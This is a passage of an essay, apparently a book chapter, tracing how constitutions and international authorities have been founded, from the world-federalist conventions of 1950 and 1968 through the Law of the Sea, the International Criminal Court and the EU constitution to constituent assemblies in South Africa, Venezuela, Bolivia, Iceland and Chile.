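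In Congress, 22 of the 96 senators and more than a hundred of the 435 representatives sponsored a resolution that would have made developing the United Nations into a world federation an official aim of American foreign policy. In June 1949 eight thousand people partly filled Madison Square Garden to support it. Pointer (2019), an officer of a federalist campaign group, identifies it as House Concurrent Resolution 64 and Senate Concurrent Resolution 56. A concurrent resolution states an opinion and has no legal force. Neither chamber adopted this one, but it is still the closest federalists have come to winning over the government of a great power.

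### Why the movement collapsed

The Korean War began in June 1950, and by the end of the year the United States, under the United Nations flag, was fighting Chinese troops. A federation that included the communist powers would now have meant sharing a government with the enemy. The anti-communist campaign at home had already reached the federalists. At Senate hearings in 1950, witnesses from patriotic societies and the Veterans of Foreign Wars called the United World Federalists subversive. State legislatures withdrew their resolutions supporting world government one after another. Virginia's senate explained that world government would mean giving up national sovereignty, as the federalists had acknowledged. In 1952 a Senate committee approved a ban on federal money for organisations that promoted world government or world citizenship.

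Moscow disliked the federalists just as much, and its radio service called Meyer "the fig leaf of American imperialism." Meyer joined the Central Intelligence Agency in 1951, which made the accusation harder to rebut.

Members left more slowly than politicians did. By Yoder's figures, membership fell from about 45,000 in 1949 to about 40,000 in 1951, after the hearings and the first year of the Korean War, and then to about 17,000 by the mid-1950s. This timing fits several years of suspicion, when membership became an embarrassment or a career risk, better than it fits the war alone, which should have caused most of the loss sooner. In 1953 a Californian teacher won more than $50,000 in damages after a broadcaster called her a communist because she belonged to the organisation.

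Yoder accepts that McCarthyism did great damage but partly blames the federalists. They had argued that nationalism was the basic threat to humanity, but when nationalists attacked them, they tried to prove that they were good nationalists. Cranston announced that communists could not join. Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who became the organisation's president in 1952, told an audience in Maryland that his real flag was the American one. In 1951 the organisation accepted a partial federation in case the Soviet Union stayed out, close to the position it had rejected four years earlier. Yoder thinks it should have stayed idealistic and fought back, and Cousins later concluded that it had been strongest "when its message was purest."

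The difficulty with this argument is that the organisers of the 1950 Geneva convention did refuse to soften their demands, and they attracted far less support than the United World Federalists had. Refusing to compromise might have preserved more self-respect, but there is little sign that it would have prevented the loss of members.

Other historians answer, much as Niebuhr did, that the idea never had a chance without a world community. This may explain why no world government appeared, but it does not explain well why support collapsed, since the world was no more of a community in 1948, when legislatures were passing resolutions, than in 1951, when they were repealing them. Supporting the idea had become politically riskier, because a vote for world government expressed a hope about the United Nations in 1947 but looked like a concession to Stalin by 1950. The early support was real,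 but most of it probably came from people who had never had to choose between world government and something else they wanted.

### One delegate per million: Geneva, 1950

Fyke Farmer, a Nashville lawyer, thought the United World Federalists misunderstood where authority comes from. His undated pamphlet *Plan for Representation in World Constituent Assembly at Geneva, 1950*, apparently from the second half of 1948, argued that governments could not hand over powers of war and peace because those powers belonged to the people. This is Sieyès's argument applied to the world. Farmer therefore wanted an assembly of elected delegates, one for every million inhabitants of each country.

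His plan for the United States was surprisingly practical:

1. State legislatures would pass a short act, for which he supplied the text, calling an election for the first Monday in May 1950.
2. Anyone with 500 signatures could stand. Members of Congress and federal officials could not, because their positions tied them to official policy.
3. The country would elect 131 delegates, including three from Tennessee, and pay them a senator's salary.
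4. The assembly would meet in Geneva that autumn and stay until it had agreed on a constitution.
5. Congress would call a convention, elected in proportion to population, to accept or reject the text. Until then the constitution would have no legal effect in the United States.

The ban on office-holders dealt with what Elster, writing almost half a century later, calls institutional interest. The funding plan was weaker. Farmer hoped that states would pay a share and that the organisers could sell bonds redeemable in a future world currency, so investors would lose everything unless the assembly founded a world government. He also relied on Congress to call the ratifying convention, although it had no duty to do so.

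In Europe the Crusade for World Government, led by the British Labour MP Henry Usborne, planned unofficial ballots modelled on Britain's Peace Ballot of 1935, in which about eleven million people had answered questions about the League of Nations. In November 1948 Garry Davis, a former American bomber pilot who had given up his citizenship, interrupted the General Assembly in Paris to demand a world constitutional assembly, and guards removed him. His supporters later claimed 750,000 registered world citizens in more than 150 countries. The United Nations had only sixty members in 1950, so the list must have included many colonies.

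Tennessee is the only American state known to have held an official election for the assembly. Farmer's rule would have produced about 2,500 delegates worldwide, including three from Tennessee. The Peoples' World Convention met in Geneva from 30 December 1950 to 5 January 1951. Its sponsors, who only lent their names and did not have to attend, included Einstein, Thomas Mann, Albert Camus, John Steinbeck and Robert Hutchins, who had led the Chicago committee.

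The usual attendance figure is 500 people from 45 countries, but it comes from a Nashville newspaper story of 26 November 1950, nearly five weeks before the convention opened, so it is at best a forecast. The great majority of those present had not been elected and could speak only for themselves or their organisations. They produced no constitution. Usborne afterwards worked on an association of members of parliament, who had been elected.

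### The Iselys and the convention of 1968

Philip and Margaret Isely, who owned a health-food business in Colorado, had worked on the arrangements for Geneva. In 1958 they helped to start a committee for a new world constitutional convention, which became the World Constitution and Parliament Association in 1966. Thane Read, an economist from Arizona, wrote an appeal that combined two of the rival routes by inviting both governments and peoples to send delegates.

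The appeal's signatories included Martin Luther King, Bertrand Russell, Linus Pauling and President Ayub Khan of Pakistan. An Arizona newspaper reported in 1962 that Pakistan had named its delegates, and the organisers claimed commitments from fifty nations. They then held three preparatory congresses. The first, at Denver in 1963, drew 126 people from 15 countries. At Milan in 1965, the delegates argued about whether government representatives or people's representatives should have more power, and decided to hold a peoples' parliament alongside the convention.

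The convention opened at Interlaken on 27 August 1968 and moved to Wolfach on 2 September. About 200 people came from 27 countries, with the largest groups from the United States, France, India, Britain, Switzerland and West Germany. Swiss newspapers covered the opening, so there is evidence for it beyond the organisers' own account. Distinguished participants included R. K. Nehru, a former head of India's foreign ministry; the German pastor Martin Niemöller; and Elisabeth Mann Borgese. The organisers' phrase "representing 27 countries" is misleading, because nothing suggests that any government had authorised a delegation to found a world state. According to the organisers' history, East Europeans could not come because Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia six days before the opening.

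The meeting at Wolfach chose a drafting commission chaired by Philip Isely. The association began issuing laws before it had written a constitution. At the end of 1971 it convened an Emergency Council of World Trustees in Santa Barbara, California, which issued a decree outlawing nuclear and biological weapons. By the organisers' count, 229 people from 54 countries signed it, but the nuclear powers did not respond.

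Isely and three lawyers from India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka did most of the drafting in early 1972, working from Isely's nineteen-page outline. As in Chicago, the person who brought a text decided what the others would discuss. The association sent out a first draft in November 1974 and revised it in 1976 after receiving comments, which was more than the Chicago committee did. In June 1977, at Innsbruck, 138 delegates from 25 countries went through the draft clause by clause and unanimously adopted it as the Constitution for the Federation of Earth. These attendance figures also come from the organisers and are lower than those for 1968. Further sessions amended the text in 1978–79 and 1991.

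### The ratification clause

The constitution provides for a parliament of three houses. Voters in a thousand districts would elect the House of Peoples, and national governments or legislatures would choose the House of Nations. Those two houses would elect the House of Counsellors from candidates nominated by universities and similar bodies.

Article 17, on ratification, is meant to deal with governments that refuse to ratify. National legislatures give preliminary approval by simple majority, and the people then decide in a referendum, which counts if at least a quarter of eligible voters take part. If a government has not started this process within six months, the campaigners may run their own referendum, which needs a turnout of only 10%.

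The threshold was so low that, with a turnout of 10%, slightly more than 5% of a country's eligible voters could approve the constitution on behalf of all of them, in a vote that the campaigners themselves had organised. People who stayed away because they thought the referendum a stunt would have made it easier to pass.

The first stage of world government begins when 25 countries with more than 100,000 people each have ratified. The 25 smallest countries that qualify today together have about ten million inhabitants, roughly one in 800 people worldwide. Later stages require far more countries and people, so the drafters did not intend a few small countries to govern the world. Still, the Isely rule made it easy to declare success without the countries whose consent would matter most. Clark and Sohn's rule required ratification by every one of the largest nations, which made success unlikely.

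The constitution has not met its ratification threshold. No country had ratified it by 2024, and the personal ratifications that many individuals have signed do not count under Article 17.

### Laws that nobody had to obey

In case ratification took time, the drafters included Article 19, which lets supporters set up provisional institutions before any country ratifies. On that basis the association opened a Provisional World Parliament in Brighton, England, in September 1982, with Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, a former president of the UN General Assembly, as the inaugural speaker. Independent records confirm that India's president, Zail Singh, opened the second session in New Delhi in 1985. By December 2025 the parliament had met sixteen times and, by its own numbering, passed 91 World Legislative Acts, none of which any state recognises.

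The US State Department refused visas to about a hundred delegates to the world parliament's third session, held at Miami Beach in 1987. Most of them were from India, Sri Lanka and Africa.

Sieyès had said that in an emergency anyone may call the nation's delegates together, and the federalists did what he recommended, so they were not simply naive. They had an emergency, a meeting place and a serious text, but nobody with power had agreed beforehand to treat the result as binding, or even to put it to a vote. Famous sponsors and signatures could not supply that agreement. The presidents and judges who opened sessions risked nothing, because the acts passed there imposed no duties on their countries.

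Farmer was right to want properly elected delegates. If every country had held his election, governments would have found it hard to ignore 2,500 delegates with millions of votes behind them. But an election would not have been enough by itself. Voters chose the Frankfurt assembly of 1848, and it still failed. The Philadelphia delegates succeeded without a popular vote because the state legislatures went along with them. A private committee can meet, draft and sign a constitution as a founding convention does, but the constitution takes effect only if other people obey it.

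Many federalists eventually reached the same conclusion. The international federation of their organisations turned to agreements that governments might sign, and in the 1990s it helped lead the campaign for an international criminal court.

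## New authority created by treaty: the seabed, the International Criminal Court and the European constitution

Federalists who turned from private conventions to treaties accepted that only governments could create a new authority. In return, the treaties that governments ratified would bind them. Since the 1970s, governments have tried to create such authorities by treaty for the minerals of the deep seabed, for people accused of the worst international crimes, and for the European Union as a whole.

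| | Law of the Sea, 1973–82 | Rome, 1998 | European Convention, 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | UN General Assembly | UN General Assembly | Leaders of the 15 EU member states |
| Delegates | Government representatives, from 157 states at the last session | Government representatives, from 160 states | 105 members, of whom 56 came from national parliaments |
| Voting rule | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds | Consensus, as the chairman judged it |
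| Ratification rule | 60 states | 60 states | All 25 member states |
| Who stayed out | The United States, and at first most industrial countries | The United States, China, Russia and India, among others | Nobody, but French and Dutch voters stopped the text |

### A constitution for the oceans

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the ocean floor beyond national limits should be the common heritage of mankind, under an international body that would share the proceeds. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, who had helped to reissue the Chicago draft two years earlier, became one of the idea's main promoters. In *A First Step*, about five years after Pardo's speech, she argued that a new authority for the oceans would be easier to create than a reformed United Nations, because nobody owned the oceans and few interests were established there. She argued that if the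 "Constitution for the Oceans" worked, it could serve as a model for the "Constitution for the World". She was pleased to report that Louis Sohn, who had rewritten the UN Charter with Grenville Clark, was now one of the chief architects of the American government's own draft.

Malta's draft treaty of 1971 would have put the whole ocean under one regime, while the other official drafts covered only the seabed. The conference that the General Assembly called for 1973 had to deal with everything from fishing to warships, and its delegates took instructions from their governments. They agreed to look for consensus on a single package and to vote only when that failed. No state could ratify only the parts it liked.

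A package lets negotiators trade one issue for another, but some of those trades weakened Pardo's idea. Coastal states won exclusive rights over fish, oil and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from shore, an area that includes more than a third of the ocean and nearly all the valuable fisheries. The new International Seabed Authority got control of the minerals farther out, mainly metal-rich lumps called nodules that lie several kilometres down.

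Nobody could mine in that area without a contract from the Authority. An applicant had to offer two sites of similar value, and the Authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners would have had to sell the Enterprise their technology. Limits on output would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

President Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, objected to most of this. Its constitutional objection was that a review conference, meeting fifteen years after commercial mining began, could change the mining rules, and that a change ratified by three-quarters of the member states would bind all of them. The Senate would then have lost its right to approve American treaty obligations.

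On 30 April 1982 the United States demanded a vote on the Convention on the Law of the Sea and lost by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. According to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela also voted against. Only the United States voted no chiefly because of mining; Turkey and Venezuela were mainly worried about sea boundaries. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. According to Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982), the American position disturbed even some mining companies. Perhaps they expected banks to refuse loans for mines on sites that most of the world thought belonged to everyone.

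### The insiders rewrite the terms

The Law of the Sea Convention needed 60 ratifications to take effect. Guyana ratified it in November 1993, becoming the sixtieth country to do so, and the treaty was due to enter into force a year later. Almost all the ratifiers were developing countries, and the seabed mining authority the treaty created was about to begin without any member that had the money and equipment to mine.

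Successive UN secretaries-general had been holding talks about this since 1990, and the approaching date helped bring the talks to an end. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a further agreement that was officially about implementing the seabed rules but cancelled many of them. It removed the forced sale of technology and the limits on output, and freed governments from any duty to fund the Enterprise. It also took away the review conference's power to impose amendments.

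The agreement also changed who could block a decision. It sorted the 36 members of the Authority's Council into chambers. The largest consumers of the metals, the largest investors in seabed mining and the largest exporters each got a chamber of four, and any three members of one chamber could stop a decision. One consumer seat was reserved for the country with the largest economy when the treaty took effect, which negotiators intended to be the United States.

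Germany, Japan, France, Britain, China and Russia all joined within a few years. The United States signed the agreement, but the full Senate has never voted on the treaty, although its foreign relations committee approved it in 2004 and 2007. In 2012, 34 senators said they would vote no, exactly enough to defeat a treaty. Other governments had given American negotiators most of what they asked for, but the negotiators could not secure the Senate's consent.

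The rule that the US Constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it put pressure on the states that held back. After sixty states had ratified the Law of the Sea Convention, however, its members changed the seabed terms because the states that had not joined had the capital for mining.

### Mining licences from Washington

The treaty now has 172 parties (171 countries and the European Union), according to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. The Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001. Nobody has applied to it for permission to mine commercially, and no commercial seabed mine exists anywhere.

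In 1980 Congress passed a law that let the government license mining in international waters until negotiators finished the treaty. Because the United States never joined the treaty, the law is still in force as an alternative to it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up the law's use, and the Canadian firm The Metals Company soon applied through an American subsidiary. At least six other companies have followed.

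Alberts and Alegría found that in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, companies hold or have applied for rights from the United States over an area about half as large as the one the Authority has designated for mining. Some of these claims overlap areas that the Authority has already contracted out or holds in reserve, partly for the benefit of developing countries.

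The Metals Company proposes to mine about 65,000 square kilometres, up from about 25,000 in its first application, according to its *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). The company hopes that NOAA, the American ocean agency that handles these requests, will decide by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). That may be optimistic. Van Dyke, who favours the industry, heard a senior NOAA official promise the first mining permit within twelve months (*NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*). Conservation groups are also suing over an earlier step in the process.

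NOAA holds that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like sailing on them. The Authority rejects this, and the treaty forbids its members to recognise mining rights that anyone acquires outside it. The members could therefore obstruct refiners, insurers and buyers who handle American-licensed nodules. It is unknown whether they would, since nobody has yet brought any to market.

Mann Borgese's premise that the oceans had few vested interests was roughly true when she wrote. States could agree that nobody owned the nodules partly because mining them was not profitable. The Authority has never had to stop a powerful state from doing something it badly wanted to do, and the first American mining permit would test whether it can.

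### Rome, 1998

In the 1990s the world federalists found a campaign that suited them better than drafting constitutions. In 1995 the World Federalist Movement organised a coalition of private groups to press governments to create a permanent criminal court. At the Rome conference, the coalition's observers tallied the positions that delegations took in debate and published the counts, so that a small delegation could see how many others agreed with it. The coalition had no vote, but unlike the organisers at Innsbruck, it was lobbying delegates who could sign a treaty for their governments.

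The General Assembly had called the conference to finish a draft that government committees had been preparing for three years. The main dispute was about whom the International Criminal Court could try. The statute gives it power over war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide if the accused is a citizen of a member state or if the crime took place on a member's territory. The territorial rule also covers citizens of countries that never joined, so an American soldier accused of a war crime in a member state could be tried in The Hague, but only if no national court had genuinely dealt with the case.

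On the last evening of the 1998 Rome conference, the American delegation proposed that the court need a non-member state's consent before trying its nationals. Norway moved that the conference take no action on the proposal, and the motion passed by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. The delegates then adopted the statute by 120 to 7, with 21 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998). No official list shows how each state voted. JURIST's *The Rome Statute Archives* names the United States, Israel, China, Iraq and Qatar among the seven that voted against.

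The majority had already made concessions, such as allowing the Security Council to suspend an investigation for a year at a time, which gives the permanent members some influence whether or not they join. The majority refused to go further because a court that needed the consent of a suspect's government could rarely try the people most likely to deserve trial.

Like the Law of the Sea Convention, the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court needed 60 ratifications to take effect. Ten states deposited theirs together on 11 April 2002, taking the total to 66, and the court's jurisdiction began on 1 July, less than four years after the statute was adopted. Membership has since grown to 125 states, nearly two-thirds of the UN's members. China never signed. President Clinton signed for the United States, but his successor told the UN that the country would not ratify. Russia signed in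 2000, never ratified and withdrew its signature in 2016. India, Indonesia and Pakistan have not joined either, and these six countries together have nearly half the world's people.

### Sanctions and withdrawals, 2025 and 2026

The court has issued arrest warrants for the leaders of two non-members, Vladimir Putin of Russia and Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel. It could do so because the alleged crimes took place in Ukraine and Palestine. Palestine has been a member since 2015. Ukraine joined only in 2025, two years after the warrant for Putin, but it had already accepted the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory. The court has no police, so it relies on members to make arrests. Neither man is in custody, and Tajikistan, then a full member, did not arrest Putin when he visited in 2025.

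President Trump sanctioned individual court officials during his first term, and President Biden lifted the sanctions. In February 2025, soon after returning to office, Trump again froze the assets of court officials and barred them from the United States. In July 2026 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced a campaign to dismantle the court and urged its members to leave. The Times of Israel's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* describes one result, Chad's decision to leave. An American official telephoned Chad's foreign minister on 23 July and asked the country to reconsider its membership, and four days later Chad said it would go.

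By late November seven states had formally begun the year-long withdrawal process, according to The Straits Times' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push*. American pressure doesn't explain all the withdrawals. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, announced their departure in September 2025, ten months before the American campaign, and blamed neocolonialism. Tajikistan withdrew after the court criticised it over Putin's visit. But Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, cancelled a withdrawal that was due to take effect on 2 June 2026, as The Brussels Times' *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC* reports.

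On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself, with a grace period that ends next April. Companies that serve the court would risk American penalties, and the threat extends well beyond American firms because banks everywhere depend on access to dollars. The court had prepared by replacing Microsoft software and making new arrangements for banking and health insurance (Financial Express, *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC*, 2026). Members also moved their annual assembly from New York to The Hague and cut it from eleven days to eight, partly because the court's president is under sanctions (Jimenez Martinez, *Governing Under Siege*, 2026).

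The main American demand is that the court try only nationals of member states, a proposal that was rejected in Rome. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the grace period an ultimatum and warns against exempting heads of state or citizens of non-members, which the press says some members have proposed. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) cites diplomats who say there are no concrete plans to amend the statute, though some think members could "clarify" when the court may prosecute leaders of non-member states.

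Members that wanted to give in could not do so quickly. Two-thirds of the member states must adopt an amendment and, for a change to jurisdiction of this kind, seven-eighths must ratify it. Seven-eighths of 125 is 110 states, so any sixteen could block the change. On paper, the low threshold for creating the court and the high threshold for changing it together protect it from a quick bargain. Sanctions could still stop the court from working, even if its legal powers remained intact.

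Even so, the court is exercising authority over a former head of state against his will, which no federalist convention managed. The trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, opened on 30 November 2026. He had taken his country out of the court in 2019, but the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while a state was a member. It can try him because the Philippines once ratified its treaty and later handed him over.

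### Europe tries a convention

Europe's governments had been transferring powers to common institutions since the 1950s through treaties that officials negotiated in private. In December 2001 the leaders of the European Union's fifteen member states met at Laeken, in Belgium, and called a convention to prepare the next treaty more openly. They gave it some sixty questions and allowed it to answer with a list of options.

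The Convention on the Future of Europe produced a constitution. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a former French president, chaired it with two vice-chairmen. The fifteen member states and thirteen candidate countries each had one government representative and two from their national parliament. The European Parliament sent sixteen members and the European Commission sent two. The candidate countries' representatives could speak freely but could not block a consensus among the member states.

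The convention took no votes. Giscard, its chairman, judged when the members had reached agreement, and a small steering group wrote the articles. The most disputed ones, on who would hold power in the Union, appeared only in the last months. This gave Giscard the same advantage that Borgese had gained in Chicago by arriving with a finished text. Yet he could not ignore the governments, because they would negotiate over whatever the convention produced, and several foreign ministers took seats in it to influence the draft early.

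The governments kept most of the text. In December 2003 they failed to agree because Spain and Poland wanted to keep the generous voting weights the existing rules gave them. After a change of government in Madrid, they settled on a formula under which most laws would need the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. The leaders signed the treaty in Rome on 29 October 2004. Ten new members had joined in May, so all 25 states had to ratify it.

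### Twenty-five yeses

If each state ratifies with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the arithmetic used earlier for Philadelphia gives the chance that all of them do:

$$0.9^{25}\approx 0.07$$

For a 90% chance that all 25 states would ratify, each would have to be about 99.6% likely to do so. If any twenty had been enough, the chance of success would have been about 97% with each state 90% likely to ratify.

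In a declaration attached to the constitutional treaty, the signatories promised that if four-fifths of the states (twenty of the twenty-five) had ratified after two years and others were in difficulty, the leaders would discuss the matter. A working draft written inside the European Commission in 2002 had gone much further. It would have let the constitution take effect without the states that refused it, and those states would have left the Union on agreed terms. Governments did not adopt this European version of the American nine-state rule.

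Nine states had approved the European constitutional treaty when France voted on 29 May 2005. About 55% voted no, on a turnout of 69%, and three days later about 62% of Dutch voters did the same. In polls taken afterwards, French opponents most often gave fears about jobs as their reason, and Dutch opponents most often said they had too little information. Neither reason is mainly an objection to the constitution's articles, which suggests that good drafting cannot protect a convention's text from voters' general discontent. After the two votes, Britain and several other countries postponed their own referendums.

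The calculation treats a refusal as final, but in Europe it often isn't. Danish voters rejected one treaty in 1992 and accepted it with some exemptions in 1993, and Irish voters did much the same with another in 2001 and 2002. If each refusing state later accepts with probability 0.8, its overall chance of ratifying rises from 0.9 to 0.98, and the chance that all 25 ratify rises from 7% to about 60%. But governments did not dare to ask the French and Dutch the same question again, because both countries were founding members, turnout was high, and the results were clear. It was also hard to imagine the union going ahead without France, so even the rule of twenty might not have saved the constitution.

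### What survived in the Lisbon Treaty

After two years of what they called reflection, the governments rewrote the constitution as a set of amendments to the existing treaties and signed it in Lisbon in December 2007. They dropped the word "constitution" and the articles on the flag and anthem, and renamed the post of foreign minister. They kept the new voting formula, the permanent president of the European Council, a binding charter of rights and the first explicit right to leave the Union, which Britain later used.

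France and the Netherlands approved the Lisbon Treaty through their parliaments instead of holding new referendums. Only Ireland, whose constitution required it, held a referendum, and its voters rejected the treaty in June 2008. The other governments offered assurances on taxation, neutrality and abortion, and promised that every state would keep its own member of the Commission. Ireland then voted yes in October 2009, and the treaty took effect on 1 December.

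The governments can fairly say that nobody was bound without consent, since every national parliament had approved. Critics answer that the leaders had put the question to voters in two countries and then found a way round their answer. I think the critics are largely right about legitimacy, but the outcome also shows that governments had the power to go ahead anyway.

The EU's governments already shared a market, a budget and a court, so they had strong reasons to keep trying until everyone agreed. The members of a new world body would start without those ties.

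### Threshold and membership

A low ratification threshold allows a treaty to create an authority without the strongest states. Even if each of the 160 states at the Rome conference had been as likely to refuse as to ratify, the chance of reaching sixty ratifications would have been above 99.9%. But any state's ratification counted equally toward the threshold. Most early parties to the seabed treaty had no seabed miners to restrain, and most early members of the International Criminal Court had few soldiers abroad. Both bodies later gained members, but the United States has joined neither.

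A high ratification threshold gives any of the strongest states, and often weaker ones too, a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force because it lacks ratifications from nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia.

Some negotiators have tried a rule between the two. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 ratifiers, including industrial countries that produced at least 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia about 17%. Once the United States refused, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which delayed its decision until late 2004. Weighting ratifications by emissions reduced the number of countries with a veto, but the United States, the largest emitter,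 still stayed out.

The effect of a state's absence depends on what the authority does. The International Criminal Court can try a Philippine president without American membership. A nuclear test ban achieves much less if it leaves out a country that could test weapons, so its negotiators named the states that had to ratify it. A body with the power to forbid AI development would have the same reason to name the states it needed.

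## National constituent assemblies since 1990

Authority over advanced AI would have to work more like a national constitution than a treaty, so it matters which ways of founding a national government have produced lasting constitutions. Countries have adopted well over a hundred constitutions since the 1970s, enough for political scientists to compare them statistically. Their data leave out assemblies whose texts never took effect, though some of the most instructive recent cases are failures.

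### South Africa: a court that sent the text back

By 1993 neither main party in South Africa could impose a constitution on the other. The National Party government controlled the army and the civil service but could not govern the black majority or end the country's isolation. The African National Congress (ANC) was certain to win a free election but could not defeat the army. The ANC wanted an elected assembly to write the constitution, but the government wanted the parties to agree on the text before anyone voted, because its supporters were a small minority.

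In late 1993 South Africa's negotiators wrote an interim constitution with 34 principles that the final text had to respect, among them independent courts, protected rights and real powers for the provinces. Nobody could amend the principles. Voters elected a parliament in April 1994, and its two houses sat together as a constituent assembly of 490 members. The assembly had two years to pass a text by a two-thirds majority. The ANC had 312 seats, 15 too few to pass a text alone.

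South Africa's Constitutional Assembly asked the public for comments and received about two million, mostly signatures on petitions. It passed its text in May 1996 by 421 votes to 2. The interim constitution also required the new Constitutional Court to certify the text, and in September the court refused. The judges objected, among other things, that the provinces would have substantially less power than before and that the bill of rights was too easy to amend. The assembly made the changes in about five weeks, the court certified the new version in December, and the constitution took effect in February 1997.

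The Philadelphia delegates of 1787 ignored instructions that were as clear on paper as those given to South Africa's assembly. One difference is that in South Africa a text could not become law unless the court certified it. Only Congress could have ruled that the Philadelphia delegates had exceeded their orders, and it passed their text on to the states.

The court could have done little if the ANC had defied it, but the party had several reasons not to. It had negotiated the principles itself, whereas the Philadelphia delegates took their orders from legislatures they were planning to weaken. White officers, officials and investors could still do great damage if the settlement collapsed. The ANC also had reason to trust the judges, most of whom President Mandela had appointed. The court's president, Arthur Chaskalson, had been one of Mandela's defence lawyers in the 1960s. Finally, obeying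 the court did the party little harm, because it could go on governing under the interim constitution until the assembly had corrected its text. The framers of 1787, by contrast, would have had to fall back on an arrangement they thought was failing.

The case is weaker evidence for the power of courts than it first appears, because the judges themselves said the faults would be easy to fix, and they never had to forbid something the majority strongly wanted.

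### Venezuela: an assembly that dismissed its referees

Venezuela's Supreme Court also tried to limit a constituent assembly, but failed. On the day he took office in February 1999, President Hugo Chávez ordered a referendum on calling an assembly. The 1961 constitution had no procedure for one, but the court had ruled in January that the government could put the question to voters. In April the court struck out a phrase that would have given the assembly "original" power, which no existing law could limit, but the assembly claimed that power anyway.

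Chávez had written the election rules, and his supporters won more than 90% of the 131 seats with fewer than two-thirds of the votes. In August the assembly declared a judicial emergency, set up a commission that could dismiss judges, and took away most of Congress's work. A majority of the Supreme Court accepted the judicial decree, and the court's president resigned in protest. In December about 72% of voters approved the new constitution, on a turnout of roughly 44%. A week later the assembly removed Congress and the court and named temporary replacements, under transitional rules that were not in the text people had voted on.

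The Venezuelan assembly based its claim on Sieyès, who had argued that parliaments and courts cannot judge a dispute over the constitution that created them, which leaves no one to settle it. The French assembly used this argument against the king in 1789, while in Venezuela it helped a president who already controlled the assembly.

The Venezuelan public took part more than most, but this did not limit what the president's side could do. People voted three times in eight months, and *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* (Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer, 2018) counts the country among the few where citizens could submit ideas both before drafting and before final approval.

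In *Constitution-Making Gone Wrong* (2013), the American law professor David Landau argues from the cases of Venezuela and Bolivia that designers should focus on avoiding the worst outcomes, dictatorship or breakdown, mainly by stopping any one leader or party from writing the rules alone. Scholars such as Elster ask how an assembly can reason well and put private interests aside. Landau thinks that standard is often unrealistic, because countries tend to write constitutions when their institutions are collapsing.

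In Bolivia, Evo Morales's party won a majority in the 2006 constituent assembly but not the required two-thirds. After violent clashes, the assembly passed a draft while most of the opposition was absent. The ratifying referendum needed approval from Congress, where the opposition controlled the upper house and so had enough power to bargain. In October 2008 the two sides negotiated changes to the text, and Morales accepted a limit on his own re-election.

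Two objections to Landau seem serious. First, the term limit on Morales lasted less than five years. In April 2013 Bolivia's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that his first term did not count towards it, and he stood and won again in 2014. Second, the institutions that can restrain a new majority often belong to the old order, so a rule that protects them may also protect what people were trying to change.

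### Iceland: a text without a ratifier

Iceland's experience partly supports the second objection. After the country's banks collapsed in 2008, many Icelanders blamed politicians and wanted a new constitution written without them. In November 2010 they elected 25 people from 522 candidates, with members of parliament barred from standing. Turnout was about 37%. The Supreme Court annulled the election over faults such as numbered ballot papers, and parliament then appointed the winners to a "constitutional council" instead.

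The council worked for four months in 2011. It posted its drafts online as it wrote, received about 3,600 comments, and adopted the finished text unanimously. In a non-binding referendum in October 2012, about two-thirds of voters agreed that the text should be the basis of a new constitution. Just under half the electorate took part.

The existing constitution, however, required two successive parliaments to pass an amendment, with an election in between. The draft would have made votes count equally across the country, which threatened parties strong in rural districts. It would also have declared unowned natural resources, including fish stocks, the property of the nation. Parliament ended its session in early 2013 without voting on the bill. Parties that opposed the draft won the election that spring, and parliament never adopted it.

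Barring politicians from the drafting kept their interests out of it, as Elster would advise, but it also meant that no party had a text of its own to defend. The council had a far better claim to speak for the public than the world federalists at Innsbruck, but like them it had no commitment from the people who could put its text into force.

### Chile: two conventions, two refusals

Huge protests broke out in Chile in October 2019, and within a month most parties had agreed to let voters decide whether to replace the 1980 constitution, which dated from the Pinochet dictatorship. In October 2020, 78% voted to replace it, and 79% wanted a wholly elected convention instead of one in which members of Congress would hold half the seats.

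The election rules for Chile's convention favoured outsiders. They required near-equal numbers of men and women, reserved 17 of the 155 seats for indigenous peoples, and let independents run on joint lists as parties do. The agreement to hold the convention also set limits in advance. The text had to respect treaties, final court judgments and Chile's character as a democratic republic. Every article needed the votes of two-thirds of the members, and the convention could not change that rule.

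Chile's Constitutional Convention finished its draft in July 2022. The 388 articles would have defined Chile as a "plurinational" state, replaced the Senate with a weaker chamber of regions, and guaranteed a long list of social rights. On 4 September voters rejected the draft by 62% to 38%.

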